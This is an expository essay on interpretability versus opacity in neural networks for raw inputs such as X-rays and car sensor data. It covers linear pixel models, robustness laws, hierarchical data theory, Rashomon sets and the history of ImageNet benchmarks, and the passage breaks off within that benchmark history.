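# Opaque neural networks for raw inputs: why images, sound, text, lidar and radar lead to them, and what this costs in medical imaging and self-driving cars

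## Raw inputs, learned features and what makes a model opaque

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers by trying the formula on examples with known answers and changing the numbers until the outputs come close to the answers. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and car makers use them to find pedestrians in camera images. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, but others hold billions of numbers, and not even the people who built them can follow how a given input leads to a given output. A model that can't be followed in this way is called opaque, or a black box.

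Opaque models dominate work on images, sound, text and data from car sensors. A common explanation is that such data require them. Whether this is true matters in medicine and driving, where a wrong output can kill and people will ask why the model produced it.

### Tabular data and raw inputs

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, set two extremes of data side by side. Tabular data come in columns that each have a meaning of their own, such as age or the number of past strokes, and each column helps a little with the prediction even when nothing else is available. In raw inputs a single element (one pixel, one sound sample) carries almost no information about the answer. To a computer every raw input is a long list of numbers:

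| Input | What one element holds | Typical amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | a grey level from 0 (black) to 255 (white) | about a million pixels |
| Speech recording | the air pressure at one instant, as a positive or negative whole number | 16,000 samples a second |
| Text | the position of a word piece in a fixed list of pieces | several hundred per page |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | three coordinates of a point in space and the strength of the reflection | about 100,000 points per turn of a roof sensor |
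| Radar | distance, direction, speed towards or away from the sensor, strength of the echo | dozens to thousands of returns per sweep |

Some of these inputs are rawer than others. The number that stands for a word piece is arbitrary, so pieces 4,017 and 4,018 may have nothing in common. But the piece itself may be a whole word, and "pneumothorax" in a radiologist's report is a real hint, though the report may say "no pneumothorax". A lidar unit times a laser pulse, and an echo after 200 billionths of a second means a surface is 30 metres away, but the distance doesn't show whether the surface belongs to a child or a hedge. Radar also measures speed, using the change in the frequency of the echo. But when a car drives at 10 metres a second, everything standing still straight ahead approaches it at 10 metres a second, so speed alone doesn't distinguish a stalled lorry from a sign gantry. Both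 lidar and radar returns have to be interpreted together with their neighbours and the sweeps before and after them.

Different models have tended to work best on the two kinds of data. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that on tabular data, most methods reach similar accuracy, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the columns, turned into a probability) is often hard to beat, and neural networks generally bring no advantage. The claim about neural networks is now out of date. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents a neural network for tables with 220 million adjustable numbers, and a version of it ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets.

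Other comparisons are less one-sided. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner among ensembles of decision trees, conventional networks and an older version of TabPFN. *Beyond IID* (2026), which compares 11 models on 142 datasets, found trees and conventional networks still ahead on very large tables and on tasks where the model must predict for a group absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reports that its new model narrows those gaps without closing them. Rankings also count how often a model wins, not by how much, so a simple model may still come close. But an opaque model can now be the most accurate on tables too, not only on raw inputs.

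### One weight per pixel

It would be natural to think that a simple formula is a readable one. Chest X-rays show why this fails for raw inputs. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, worked with nearly half a million of them at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which makes 1,048,576 grey levels per image. Suppose the task is to find a nodule, a small round growth that may be an early cancer. The simplest model gives each pixel one weight:

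score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₄₈₅₇₆x₁₀₄₈₅₇₆

Here x is a pixel's grey level, w is its weight and b is a constant, and a score above zero means "nodule". The model has 1,048,577 adjustable numbers and a form familiar to statistics students. With tabular data, a weight in such a formula can be interpreted. For example, it can tell us how much one more past stroke raises the score, all else equal.

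If the patient stands two millimetres further to the left, the picture moves by about six pixels, since each pixel of an image 35 centimetres wide covers about a third of a millimetre. A radiologist would not notice the shift, but the formula now multiplies every grey level by a different weight, and the weight that used to multiply the edge of a rib multiplies lung tissue. A row of six pixels shows the effect. The weights 0, −3, 5, −3, 0, 0 reward a bright spot in third place with darker surroundings, so the row 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 scores 45. If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the score drops to −27.

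Better weights would not fix this. Shifting the image has the same effect on the score as shifting the map of weights the other way. For the score to stay the same for every image and every shift, the map must therefore look the same after every shift, which means that all its weights are equal (ignoring what happens at the borders). Such a model responds only to average brightness. More training images would not help either, because nodules turn up all over the lungs and each weight ends up as a compromise over whatever lay at that spot, rib in one patient and heart in another. The effect of shifts depends on the size of the target. An enlarged heart is hundreds of pixels wide and sits in roughly the same place in everybody, so a smooth map of weights might well detect it despite small shifts.

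A linear model on raw pixels can fail even when nothing in the image moves. Muthyala and colleagues pasted a blurred patch of eight by eight pixels into clean X-rays and gave a linear model only the small window around the patch, so that it did not have to search. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen altered image above a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 0.5. The linear model scored 0.498, and a neural network trained for the task scored 0.983. Blurring hardly changes the average grey level but shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels. Because those differences run in both directions, no fixed weighted sum of the pixels can reveal the change. The linear model scored 1.000 on a faint net-like pattern, presumably because the pattern's lines fell on the same pixels of the window each time. Weights on pixels can therefore work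 when the alignment is exact, but living patients do not line up that exactly from one image to the next.

Even then, reading the weights is risky. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two sensors on a patient's head. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, the other only the heartbeat. The best linear model subtracts the second recording from the first, with weights of 1 and −1, so anyone who takes large weights as signs of brain activity will find it in a sensor that recorded none. In another example, the sensor without the signal gets twice the weight of the sensor that has it, because it helps to cancel noise that both record. Weights on image pixels can mislead in the same way, because neighbouring pixels have much in common.

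Haufe and colleagues offer a fix for linear models. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data (a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together) gives a map of where the signal is. This requires each sensor to measure the same thing in every recording, which isn't true of pixels.

The formula is hard to interpret because of the quantities it adds up, not the addition itself. *CXR-LanIC* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier whose last step is also a weighted sum, but of named visual patterns, and its training favours using few of them. Each weight can therefore be interpreted again, although the patterns themselves come from a large neural network.

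### How a network makes its own features

The basic part of a neural network is a unit, which works much like the pixel model. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. A layer is a set of units that share the same inputs, and a network stacks layers so that each passes its outputs to the next. The network needs to replace negative totals with zero, or use some other nonlinear step, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself just a weighted sum. Without such a step, a hundred layers would be equivalent to the pixel model. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

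Training starts from random parameters. The computer runs examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error, and moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

Many image networks also use convolution, which deals with the shifting problem directly. A convolutional unit takes its inputs from a small window, say three pixels by three, and the layer applies the same nine weights at every position in the image. In the row of six pixels, the layer slides the weights −3, 5, −3 along the row. The largest response is 45 wherever the bright pixel sits, as long as it has a neighbour on each side. A later layer that keeps only the largest response therefore gives the same output before and after the shift. Training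 sets the weights, and after training on photographs, units in the first layer typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in later layers to textures and then to parts of objects, such as eyes or wheels. These patterns are called learned features because they emerge in training and no person designed them.

Real networks only partly achieve this stability. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that networks of the time could give very different outputs when an image was shifted by one pixel. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports the same weakness in DINOv2, a newer network with a different design. The probability it gave the label "golf ball" changed significantly between crops of one photograph that look almost identical to a person.

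Learned features also depend on what the training rewarded. Muthyala and colleagues took five large networks that others had trained for general use and tested the summary that each produces of a whole X-ray. A classifier working from those summaries did no better than chance on the blurred patch, with AUCs between 0.500 and 0.503, although the networks' values for the affected spot still held the information. It took an experiment to find this out because the networks are too large for anyone to work it out from their parameters. The largest of the five has 6.7 billion parameters, while AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of image recognition in 2012, has 62 million, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* by Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020).

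### Transparent in which sense?

But opacity depends on more than a model's size. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a model transparent.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which requires that a person can work through the entire calculation from the input and the parameters in a reasonable time. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, a person would need twelve days to do this for one X-ray with the pixel model. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently transparent, since a large decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

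Decomposability means that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree is labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns, much as Haufe and colleagues do, that a weight linking vaccination to the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

Finally, algorithmic transparency concerns the training method rather than the finished model. One can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee in advance for deep networks. The pixel model is transparent in this sense but not in the other two.

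Zhang and colleagues don't accept simulatability as a condition for interpretability. They count a linear model with a huge number of inputs as interpretable, in the same way that the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable although it would overwhelm any one reader. But they do require the inputs to be terms that people understand. For images, they include patches, textures and objects among such terms and exclude pixels. Lipton, by contrast, calls raw inputs intuitively meaningful. The two views are compatible if the meaning belongs to the whole image and not to each pixel, since a person can look at an X-ray and understand it but can't do the same with pixel 524,800.

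The opacity discussed so far comes from complexity. Rudin and colleagues also use "black box" for models that their owners keep secret, such as COMPAS, which courts in the United States have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is proprietary and may draw on more than 130 variables, yet it seems to be no more accurate than a small decision tree that uses a couple of them. The owner could remove this kind of opacity by publishing the formula, but publishing a large network does far less to make it understandable. Anyone can download RAD-DINO, one of the five networks in the X-ray study, which learned from some 880,000 chest X-rays, but inspecting its 87 million parameters doesn't reveal why it produces different results for two scans. A commercial product can be both secret and complex. From here on, "opaque" refers to complexity unless secrecy is named as the cause.

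There are two broad ways of responding. One is to build the model interpretable by design, under constraints that let people follow how it reaches its answer. Rudin and colleagues write the general recipe as a trade-off, in which training looks for the model f that minimises

average error of f on the examples + C × interpretability penalty of f

and the constant C sets how much error the builder would accept for a more readable model. For tabular data the penalty may simply count the end points of a decision tree. That idea does not carry over to photographs, where a model that used only a handful of pixels would be no easier to understand, so the constraint has to take another form. The builder might, for instance, require the network to justify its answer by comparing parts of the new image with parts of training images.

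The other response leaves the opaque model as it is and adds a post hoc explanation, an account of the output produced after training. It may be a sentence from a second model, a list of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which is a heatmap of the regions that supposedly mattered. Lipton sees the appeal of this approach, since it sacrifices no accuracy and people explain their own decisions only in this way. But a text generator trained to imitate human explanations can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the output. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. Rudin and colleagues point out that if a simple explanation matched the black box perfectly, the explanation could replace it.

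### The claim in two strengths

The belief that raw inputs lead to opaque models has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, any model with near-best accuracy on images, sound, text, lidar or radar must be opaque. The weak form is only that the most accurate models known happen to be opaque. A single readable model that matched the best opaque ones on a task would refute the strong form for that task. Benchmarks on which readable models fall short can't prove it, however many there are, because someone may build a better readable model next year. Whether the weak form holds can change with every new comparison.

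Much also depends on what "opaque" means. If it means that nobody can go through the calculation by hand, the strong form is almost trivially true, because just adding up the pixels of one X-ray takes days. The real dispute is over decomposability, which is whether a model can turn pixels into intermediate quantities that people can name and check, and reach its answer through those alone, without becoming less accurate. Rudin and colleagues grant that neural networks currently have the advantage on raw data, but not that the networks have to be opaque, and they hold that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict even there. The success of neural networks on images is therefore not yet an argument for the strong form, and would become one only if interpretable networks continued to be less accurate than opaque ones.

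## Theory: how much size and depth raw inputs demand

Benchmarks cannot prove the strong form of the claim, but a theorem might, because it can also cover models that nobody has built yet. The best-known theorems concern how many examples, parameters and layers a model needs when its inputs have many dimensions. They support the strong form only if we also assume that large and deep models are opaque.

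### The curse of dimensionality

Each number in an input is one dimension. Age and blood pressure make two dimensions, and a chest X-ray has about a million. Suppose a model can answer only by analogy with similar training examples, so that it needs one near every possible input. If "near" means within the same tenth of the range in every dimension, two dimensions require 100 examples and six require a million. A thumbnail of 28 by 28 pixels requires 10⁷⁸⁴, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations* (Petrini, 2023) gives the general rule, known as the curse of dimensionality, that the number of examples grows as (1/ε)^d when each of d dimensions is divided into intervals of length ε.

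Assuming that similar inputs have similar answers helps only a little. If nothing else is known about the task, the error on new inputs shrinks in proportion to P^(−1/d), where P is the number of training examples and d is the number of input columns. Halving the error then takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 4 times as many for two columns, about 1,000 times for ten and about 10¹⁵ times for fifty.

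Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, since random grey levels almost always look like static. The number of independent ways in which real images vary, called their intrinsic dimension, may be what matters. Points on a line in a room have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of one. Petrini cites an estimate of about 50 for ImageNet, a benchmark of more than ten million photographs. But even two examples per dimension would require 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, photographs, roughly a hundred million times as many as ImageNet has. Petrini concludes that low intrinsic dimension alone can't explain why networks succeed. The estimate of 50 also assumes that photographs lie on a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere, which nobody has shown.

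So the tasks that networks learn must have some further structure. Petrini proposes invariance, which means that the right answer stays the same under certain changes to the input, such as moving a dog slightly or stretching its outline. Petrini found that networks with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output), in which every unit receives the whole input, can learn to ignore irrelevant directions in the data but do poorly with smooth deformations. Convolutional networks can learn to ignore deformations, and those that ignore them more tend to be more accurate. Methods that only fit weights to general-purpose features fixed in advance avoid the curse of dimensionality only if the target is extremely smooth, and it must be smoother the more dimensions there are. This counts against generic features, but not necessarily against features that an expert designs for one task.

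### The law of robustness

It normally takes n unknowns to solve n equations, so a model with about n parameters should be able to fit n training examples, but many networks have far more. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) offer the partial explanation that networks need the extra parameters to fit the examples smoothly.

The Lipschitz constant measures smoothness as the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the constant is 1, changing an image by 0.01 (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) changes the output by at most 0.01. If it is 100, the same change could move the output from 0 to 1. A low constant therefore protects against tiny alterations that flip an answer.

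The law covers every model f in a class with p parameters. With high probability over the n training examples, each of d dimensions, the following holds up to logarithmic factors:

if the average squared error of f on the examples is at most σ² − ε, then Lip(f) ≥ C × (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the noise, the part of the variation in the labels that the input can't predict, for example because radiologists disagree about identical scans. The margin ε is how far the model's training error falls below that noise, which happens only if the model has partly memorised the noise. C is a constant that depends on the distribution of the inputs. A model needs about n parameters to fit the data, but about nd to fit it smoothly. With 10,000 examples of 100 dimensions, the square root is 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and falls to 1 only at a million.

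There are three main assumptions. The labels must contain some noise, because otherwise a small, smooth model might fit them perfectly. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and small changes to them must have limited effects on the output. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of a limited number of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that, for every function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of an output further than t from the average is at most

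2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

where c is a constant of the distribution. Take c and L to be 1 and t to be 0.5. In 10 dimensions the bound is 57%, which says little, but in 1,000 dimensions it is about 10⁻⁵⁴. A smooth function of very many variables is thus almost constant on such data. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere behave this way, and so do points from a bell curve in every dimension.

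The proof uses that near-constancy. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and the model is fixed, with Lipschitz constant L. Because its output is nearly constant, it can't be near +1 on a large share of the inputs and near −1 on another large share, so at least one of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Around half of the examples carry that label, so the chance that the model fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. For a class of N models, the chance that at least one fits is at most about N × exp(−nd/L²). If a model has p parameters, each with a limited number of meaningfully different settings, the class contains roughly exp(p) models. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

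The bound is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth model that stores every training example with its label and puts a bump around each example that fades smoothly to zero at a distance of 1. This model needs n(d + 1) numbers, hardly more than the bound requires.

### From the law to real images

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. With 784 pixels per image, nd would be about 47 million. But digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways, so Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments, networks had to classify digits correctly even after the worst possible small change to the pixels. Their accuracy jumped from about 10%, the level of guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million.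 The law predicts more parameters than the networks had at the jump, but the classical rule of one parameter per example would have predicted only tens of thousands.

ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each. If the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than that, the law gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Existing networks trained to withstand such alterations had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters when this estimate was made, so perhaps robust ImageNet models did not exist simply because nobody had made one big enough.

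Bubeck and Sellke call this discussion "highly speculative", and I think the warning applies more to the ImageNet figure than to the MNIST one. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Multiplying 40 by 14 million gives 560 million parameters, which networks already had in 2021. They go higher because data squeezed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, but nobody knows how many more. The amount of noise in real labels is also a guess. The law links training error to the worst-case sharpness of the model, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on new, altered images.

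The factor d depends on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop that assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* and allow any distribution of inputs within a ball of fixed size. Their lower bound is of order √(n/p), so a number of parameters of order n may be enough. The earlier law still holds for isoperimetric data, but its requirement of nd parameters is not universal. Wu and colleagues point to ImageNet models with 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters that fit the data robustly, and to a model with 10⁶ for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The CIFAR-10 example can't decide between the two laws, because a million is 20 times n and would also match nd if the effective dimension were 20.

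Wu and colleagues also prove a bound that holds however many parameters a network has. As the number of examples n grows in a limited space of d dimensions, neighbours with different labels get closer together, so the Lipschitz constant has to grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). For 14 million images and 50 dimensions this factor is only about 1.4, so it would hardly matter in practice.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to errors on new, altered inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) partly connects the two. The bound keeps the order n^(1/d) for all smooth models taken together, but when only models with small errors are considered, it also depends on the size of the alteration and on a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

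Other recent work extends the original law to more cases. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves versions for models with several outputs and for examples that each depend on the one before. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, treat classifiers, whose outputs jump from one class to another and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. They instead measure stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer, and again find that fitting the data well with high stability requires about nd parameters. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable. Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks can break the law if their weights are allowed to be enormous. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that two-layer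 networks of the most common design obey it whatever their weights, up to a logarithmic factor.

All these results give necessary conditions, so a large model can still be fragile. Peter cites a theoretical analysis in which models with random, untrained features stay sensitive to small changes, whatever the models' size.

The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches that level could avoid the law's conclusion. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. The law would not apply to a readable model that learned the real pattern without fitting those wrong labels, however few parameters it had.

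The law can apply to tables as well as raw inputs. A table of 100,000 patients and 20 columns would require two million parameters if it met the law's assumptions, but few people would conclude that such a table requires an opaque model.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

The law of robustness treats an input as a point in space and does not account for how its parts fit together. Images seem to consist of parts within parts, such as edges that form an eye, which is part of a face. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies this structure with artificial data called the Random Hierarchy Model.

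Each example starts as one of n_c labels. The label turns into one of m groups of s symbols, and these m groups are synonyms because they all stand for that label. Each symbol in the chosen group then turns into one of its own m synonymous groups, and so on for L levels, with v different symbols at each level. The rules are random, except that no group can stand for two different things. As a loose analogy, "dog" might become "head, body" or "muzzle, tail", and "head" might become "ear, eye" or "ear, nose". The network receives only the bottom row of symbols and the label, without the rules or the levels in between.

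In an example with groups of two symbols (s = 2), three levels (L = 3), and eight each of labels, symbols and synonyms (n_c = v = m = 8), the label becomes two symbols, then four, then the eight that form the input. Producing an input takes one choice of synonym at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom, seven in all. With eight labels and eight options for each choice, there are 8 × 8⁷ = 8⁸ possible inputs, or 16,777,216.

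Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer need a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Deep networks, with more layers than the data have levels, need only about

P* = n_c × m^L

examples to bring their error below a tenth of the error from guessing. In the example that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Each further level multiplies this number by eight but squares the number of possible inputs:

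| Levels (L) | Symbols per input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | about 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | about 280 trillion | 32,768 |

Cagnetta and colleagues tested shallow networks on two levels only. The claim that with three levels these networks would have to train on a large part of the 16.8 million inputs is an extrapolation.

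Deep networks need so few examples because small parts of the input are weakly correlated with the label. The first two symbols of each input, for example, form one of 64 possible pairs. With eight labels, each combination of a pair and a label occurs eight times on average among 4,096 examples. Since the rules are random, some pairs are more common under some labels than others, typically by about 1/√8, or 35%, in this case. Random fluctuations in a count of eight are also about 35%, so the real differences only become clear with more than about this many examples. Synonymous pairs have the same true frequencies under every label, so a learner can recognise them by their similar counts. It can then replace each pair with a single symbol, which shortens the input from eight symbols to four, and repeat the process until only the label is left.

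Trained networks do something similar. When Cagnetta and colleagues swapped bottom-level pairs for their synonyms, the values in the second layer and above hardly changed, provided the network had been trained on about P* examples. Swaps at higher levels stopped affecting the values at correspondingly later layers.

Depth alone isn't enough, though. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules under which small parts carried no information about the label, deep networks performed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks also failed when training barely changed their features from their random starting state. Their advantage comes from learning features layer by layer, which depends on data that carry information about the label at every level.

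It is harder to say whether real images are like this. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. With ten classes, the formula gives between 1,250 and 33,750 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in a photograph, and with four levels and 15 synonyms the formula would give about 506,000 examples, ten times the size of the dataset.

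The sample law began as an experimental finding with a heuristic explanation, and mathematicians have since proved part of it. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, show that a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time can learn such data from roughly m^L examples, under mild conditions. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more examples. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) contains a similar proof for another kind of hierarchy and residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input.

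*Every Layer Counts* (2026) concerns networks whose units replace negative totals with zero. It proves that for each depth there are functions that such a network can approximate only with exponentially many units, however it is trained, while a network one layer deeper can approximate them at moderate size. The theorem does not establish whether recognising a tumour or a cyclist is such a function.

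### Many good models, some of them perhaps simple

A different line of theory gives reasons to expect simple models to do well. It starts from the observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models in a class whose training error is within a small margin of the lowest, and the Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the class.

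In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. They treat every model as a point in a space, with similar models close together. If every point has a simple model within a distance δ, then any ball of radius δ contains a simple model, and so does any Rashomon set large enough to hold such a ball. A set that holds four separate balls contains at least four simple models. The argument proves that simple models exist without finding them, but it requires a large Rashomon set and simple models close to the complicated ones.

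Noise can make the set of nearly equally good models large. If chance strongly influences who repays a loan, no model can predict repayment well, and many models will come about equally close to the best achievable accuracy. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves this for one case, showing that adding noise to the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio (the share of models that are nearly as good as the best) in a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) offers practical support from tabular data, reporting that a single decision tree about five questions deep can often perform similarly to a boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many trees.

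Raw inputs put both conditions in doubt. Rudin concedes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise. There is much more noise in whether a patient with a given scan will be alive in five years than in whether a clear photograph shows a dog, because accidents and other illnesses also affect survival. If noise is what matters, the argument should apply better to prognosis from scans than to detecting pedestrians in daylight.

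The second condition, that a simple model lies close to every complicated one, is harder to meet if "simple" means what it does for tables. A decision tree of depth five tests at most five pixels of any one image. It also fails on the Random Hierarchy Model, where the label depends on all eight symbols and there is no noise that could explain the errors.

Researchers cannot yet measure a neural network's Rashomon set directly either. *VAR* (2025), a paper on visualising such sets, notes that researchers can list every member for decision trees and additive models (sums of one curve per column), but can only take incomplete samples for neural networks.

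Rudin and colleagues still argue that image networks have Rashomon sets with interpretable members. They cite networks that compare inputs with known cases, or keep different concepts in separate units, and were as accurate as their unconstrained versions. These networks are "simple" only in a looser sense, and the theorem does not guarantee that they perform nearly as well as the best opaque ones, so the case for them rests on measured accuracy.

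The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for post hoc explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models, and another training run could have produced one that works differently inside. The paper proposes fixing in advance which concepts the model has and how to calculate their contributions to an output, so that the terms of the explanation stay the same between runs even though the parameters differ.

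### Size and depth are not opacity

If the law of robustness and the Random Hierarchy Model both describe real images well, then good models of images need many parameters and several layers. The strong form also requires that people can't follow such models, but both theories include examples that people can follow.

The bump model that Bubeck and Sellke use to show that their bound is nearly tight would contain about 47 million numbers for MNIST. It is smooth and about as large as the law requires, but it is not opaque. Every number is either a pixel of a stored image or a label, so any output is easy to explain (for example, the new image is close to a particular stored 7). The model would be a poor classifier, because it outputs zero for any image that is not close to a stored one.

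Depth needn't make a model opaque either. Three lookup tables, one for each level of the data, solve the example with eight symbols perfectly. Each table lists 64 pairs and the symbol or label each pair stands for, 192 lines in all. A person could classify an input with seven lookups and explain every step. The model satisfies both simulatability and decomposability.

A network that has learned the same task will not look like those tables. Ren and colleagues point out that it is impossible in general to recover the exact rules from inputs and labels alone, and that the layers learn proxies that work equally well. Researchers can compare these proxies with the true rules when the data is artificial, but there is no list of rules for chest X-rays, and some of the patterns that help to predict a diagnosis may have no name in radiology. If the most useful patterns have no name, a model restricted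 to named ones will lose accuracy, and the strong form could be true for that task. The theorems on size and depth can't settle this, because they hold whether or not people have names for what the layers compute.

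## Benchmarks: hand-made features against learned ones

Before 2012, engineers who worked with images or sound rarely gave a model the raw numbers. They designed features, which are formulas that turn pixels or sound samples into quantities more closely related to the answer, and trained a model on those. A person had written every formula and knew what it measured. Learned features then overtook hand-made ones on one benchmark after another. A model can be hard to follow even when its features are hand-made, and most of the models that lost were opaque too. Still, these results are probably the main reason people believe that raw inputs require opaque models.

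### Images

The best-known hand-made image feature is SIFT, which describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. The usual version divides the patch into a four-by-four grid of cells. At each pixel, it calculates the direction in which brightness rises fastest and how steep the rise is. It sorts the directions into eight groups and adds up the steepness for each group in each cell, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. If the patch moves by one pixel, most pixels stay in the same cell, so the numbers hardly change. Without any training, SIFT therefore reduces the shifting problem that makes a model with one weight per pixel fail.

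A photograph contains thousands of patches, but a classifier needs a single list of numbers of fixed length. The Fisher vector was a popular way to produce one. Engineers first fitted a few hundred bell curves to patches from many images, so that each curve represented a common type of patch. For a new image, they recorded how far its patches deviated from each curve, on average and in spread. Typically, they used 256 curves and compressed each patch to 64 numbers, which gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers per image. A linear classifier for 1,000 categories then needs about 33 million weights. A single SIFT number is easy to explain, but a number in a Fisher vector may be the average deviation of a compressed gradient count from one of 256 unnamed patch types.

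The decisive comparison came in the annual ImageNet challenge. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, every group trained on the same set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A model could name five categories per image, and its answer counted as correct if one of them matched the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the challenge's own history, explains that a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a model should not lose points for naming both.

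| Year | Entry | Features | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | hand-made | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (winner) | hand-made | 25.8% |
| 2012 | ISI (runner-up) | hand-made | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (winner) | learned | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (winner) | learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (winner) | learned | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet (winner) | learned | 2.25% |

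AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered for the University of Toronto, worked directly on the colour values of the pixels and had 60 million parameters. Its often-quoted error of 15.3% comes from a version that also trained on extra ImageNet pictures. Trained on the same data as the runner-up, AlexNet was 9.8 percentage points ahead. The hand-made systems had hardly improved in the year before.

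Most teams switched to learned features at once. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. Hand-made features lasted a little longer in object detection, where a model also has to find every object in the picture. The Amsterdam team that won the 2013 detection contest relied on hand-made colour descriptors and used a network only to rescore the results.

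GoogLeNet had roughly a tenth as many parameters as AlexNet and made fewer than half as many errors, so more parameters do not explain the later progress.

The organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the winning network's error rate was well below the 5% or so of a trained person. Researchers still use the images but usually count only a model's first answer. On that measure, the top network on CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1K*, a page that collects published results, has 2.1 billion parameters and gets 91% correct. Part of the remaining error comes from the labels. Peychev, Müller and colleagues note in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models already exceed 95% when scored against newer, more careful sets of labels.

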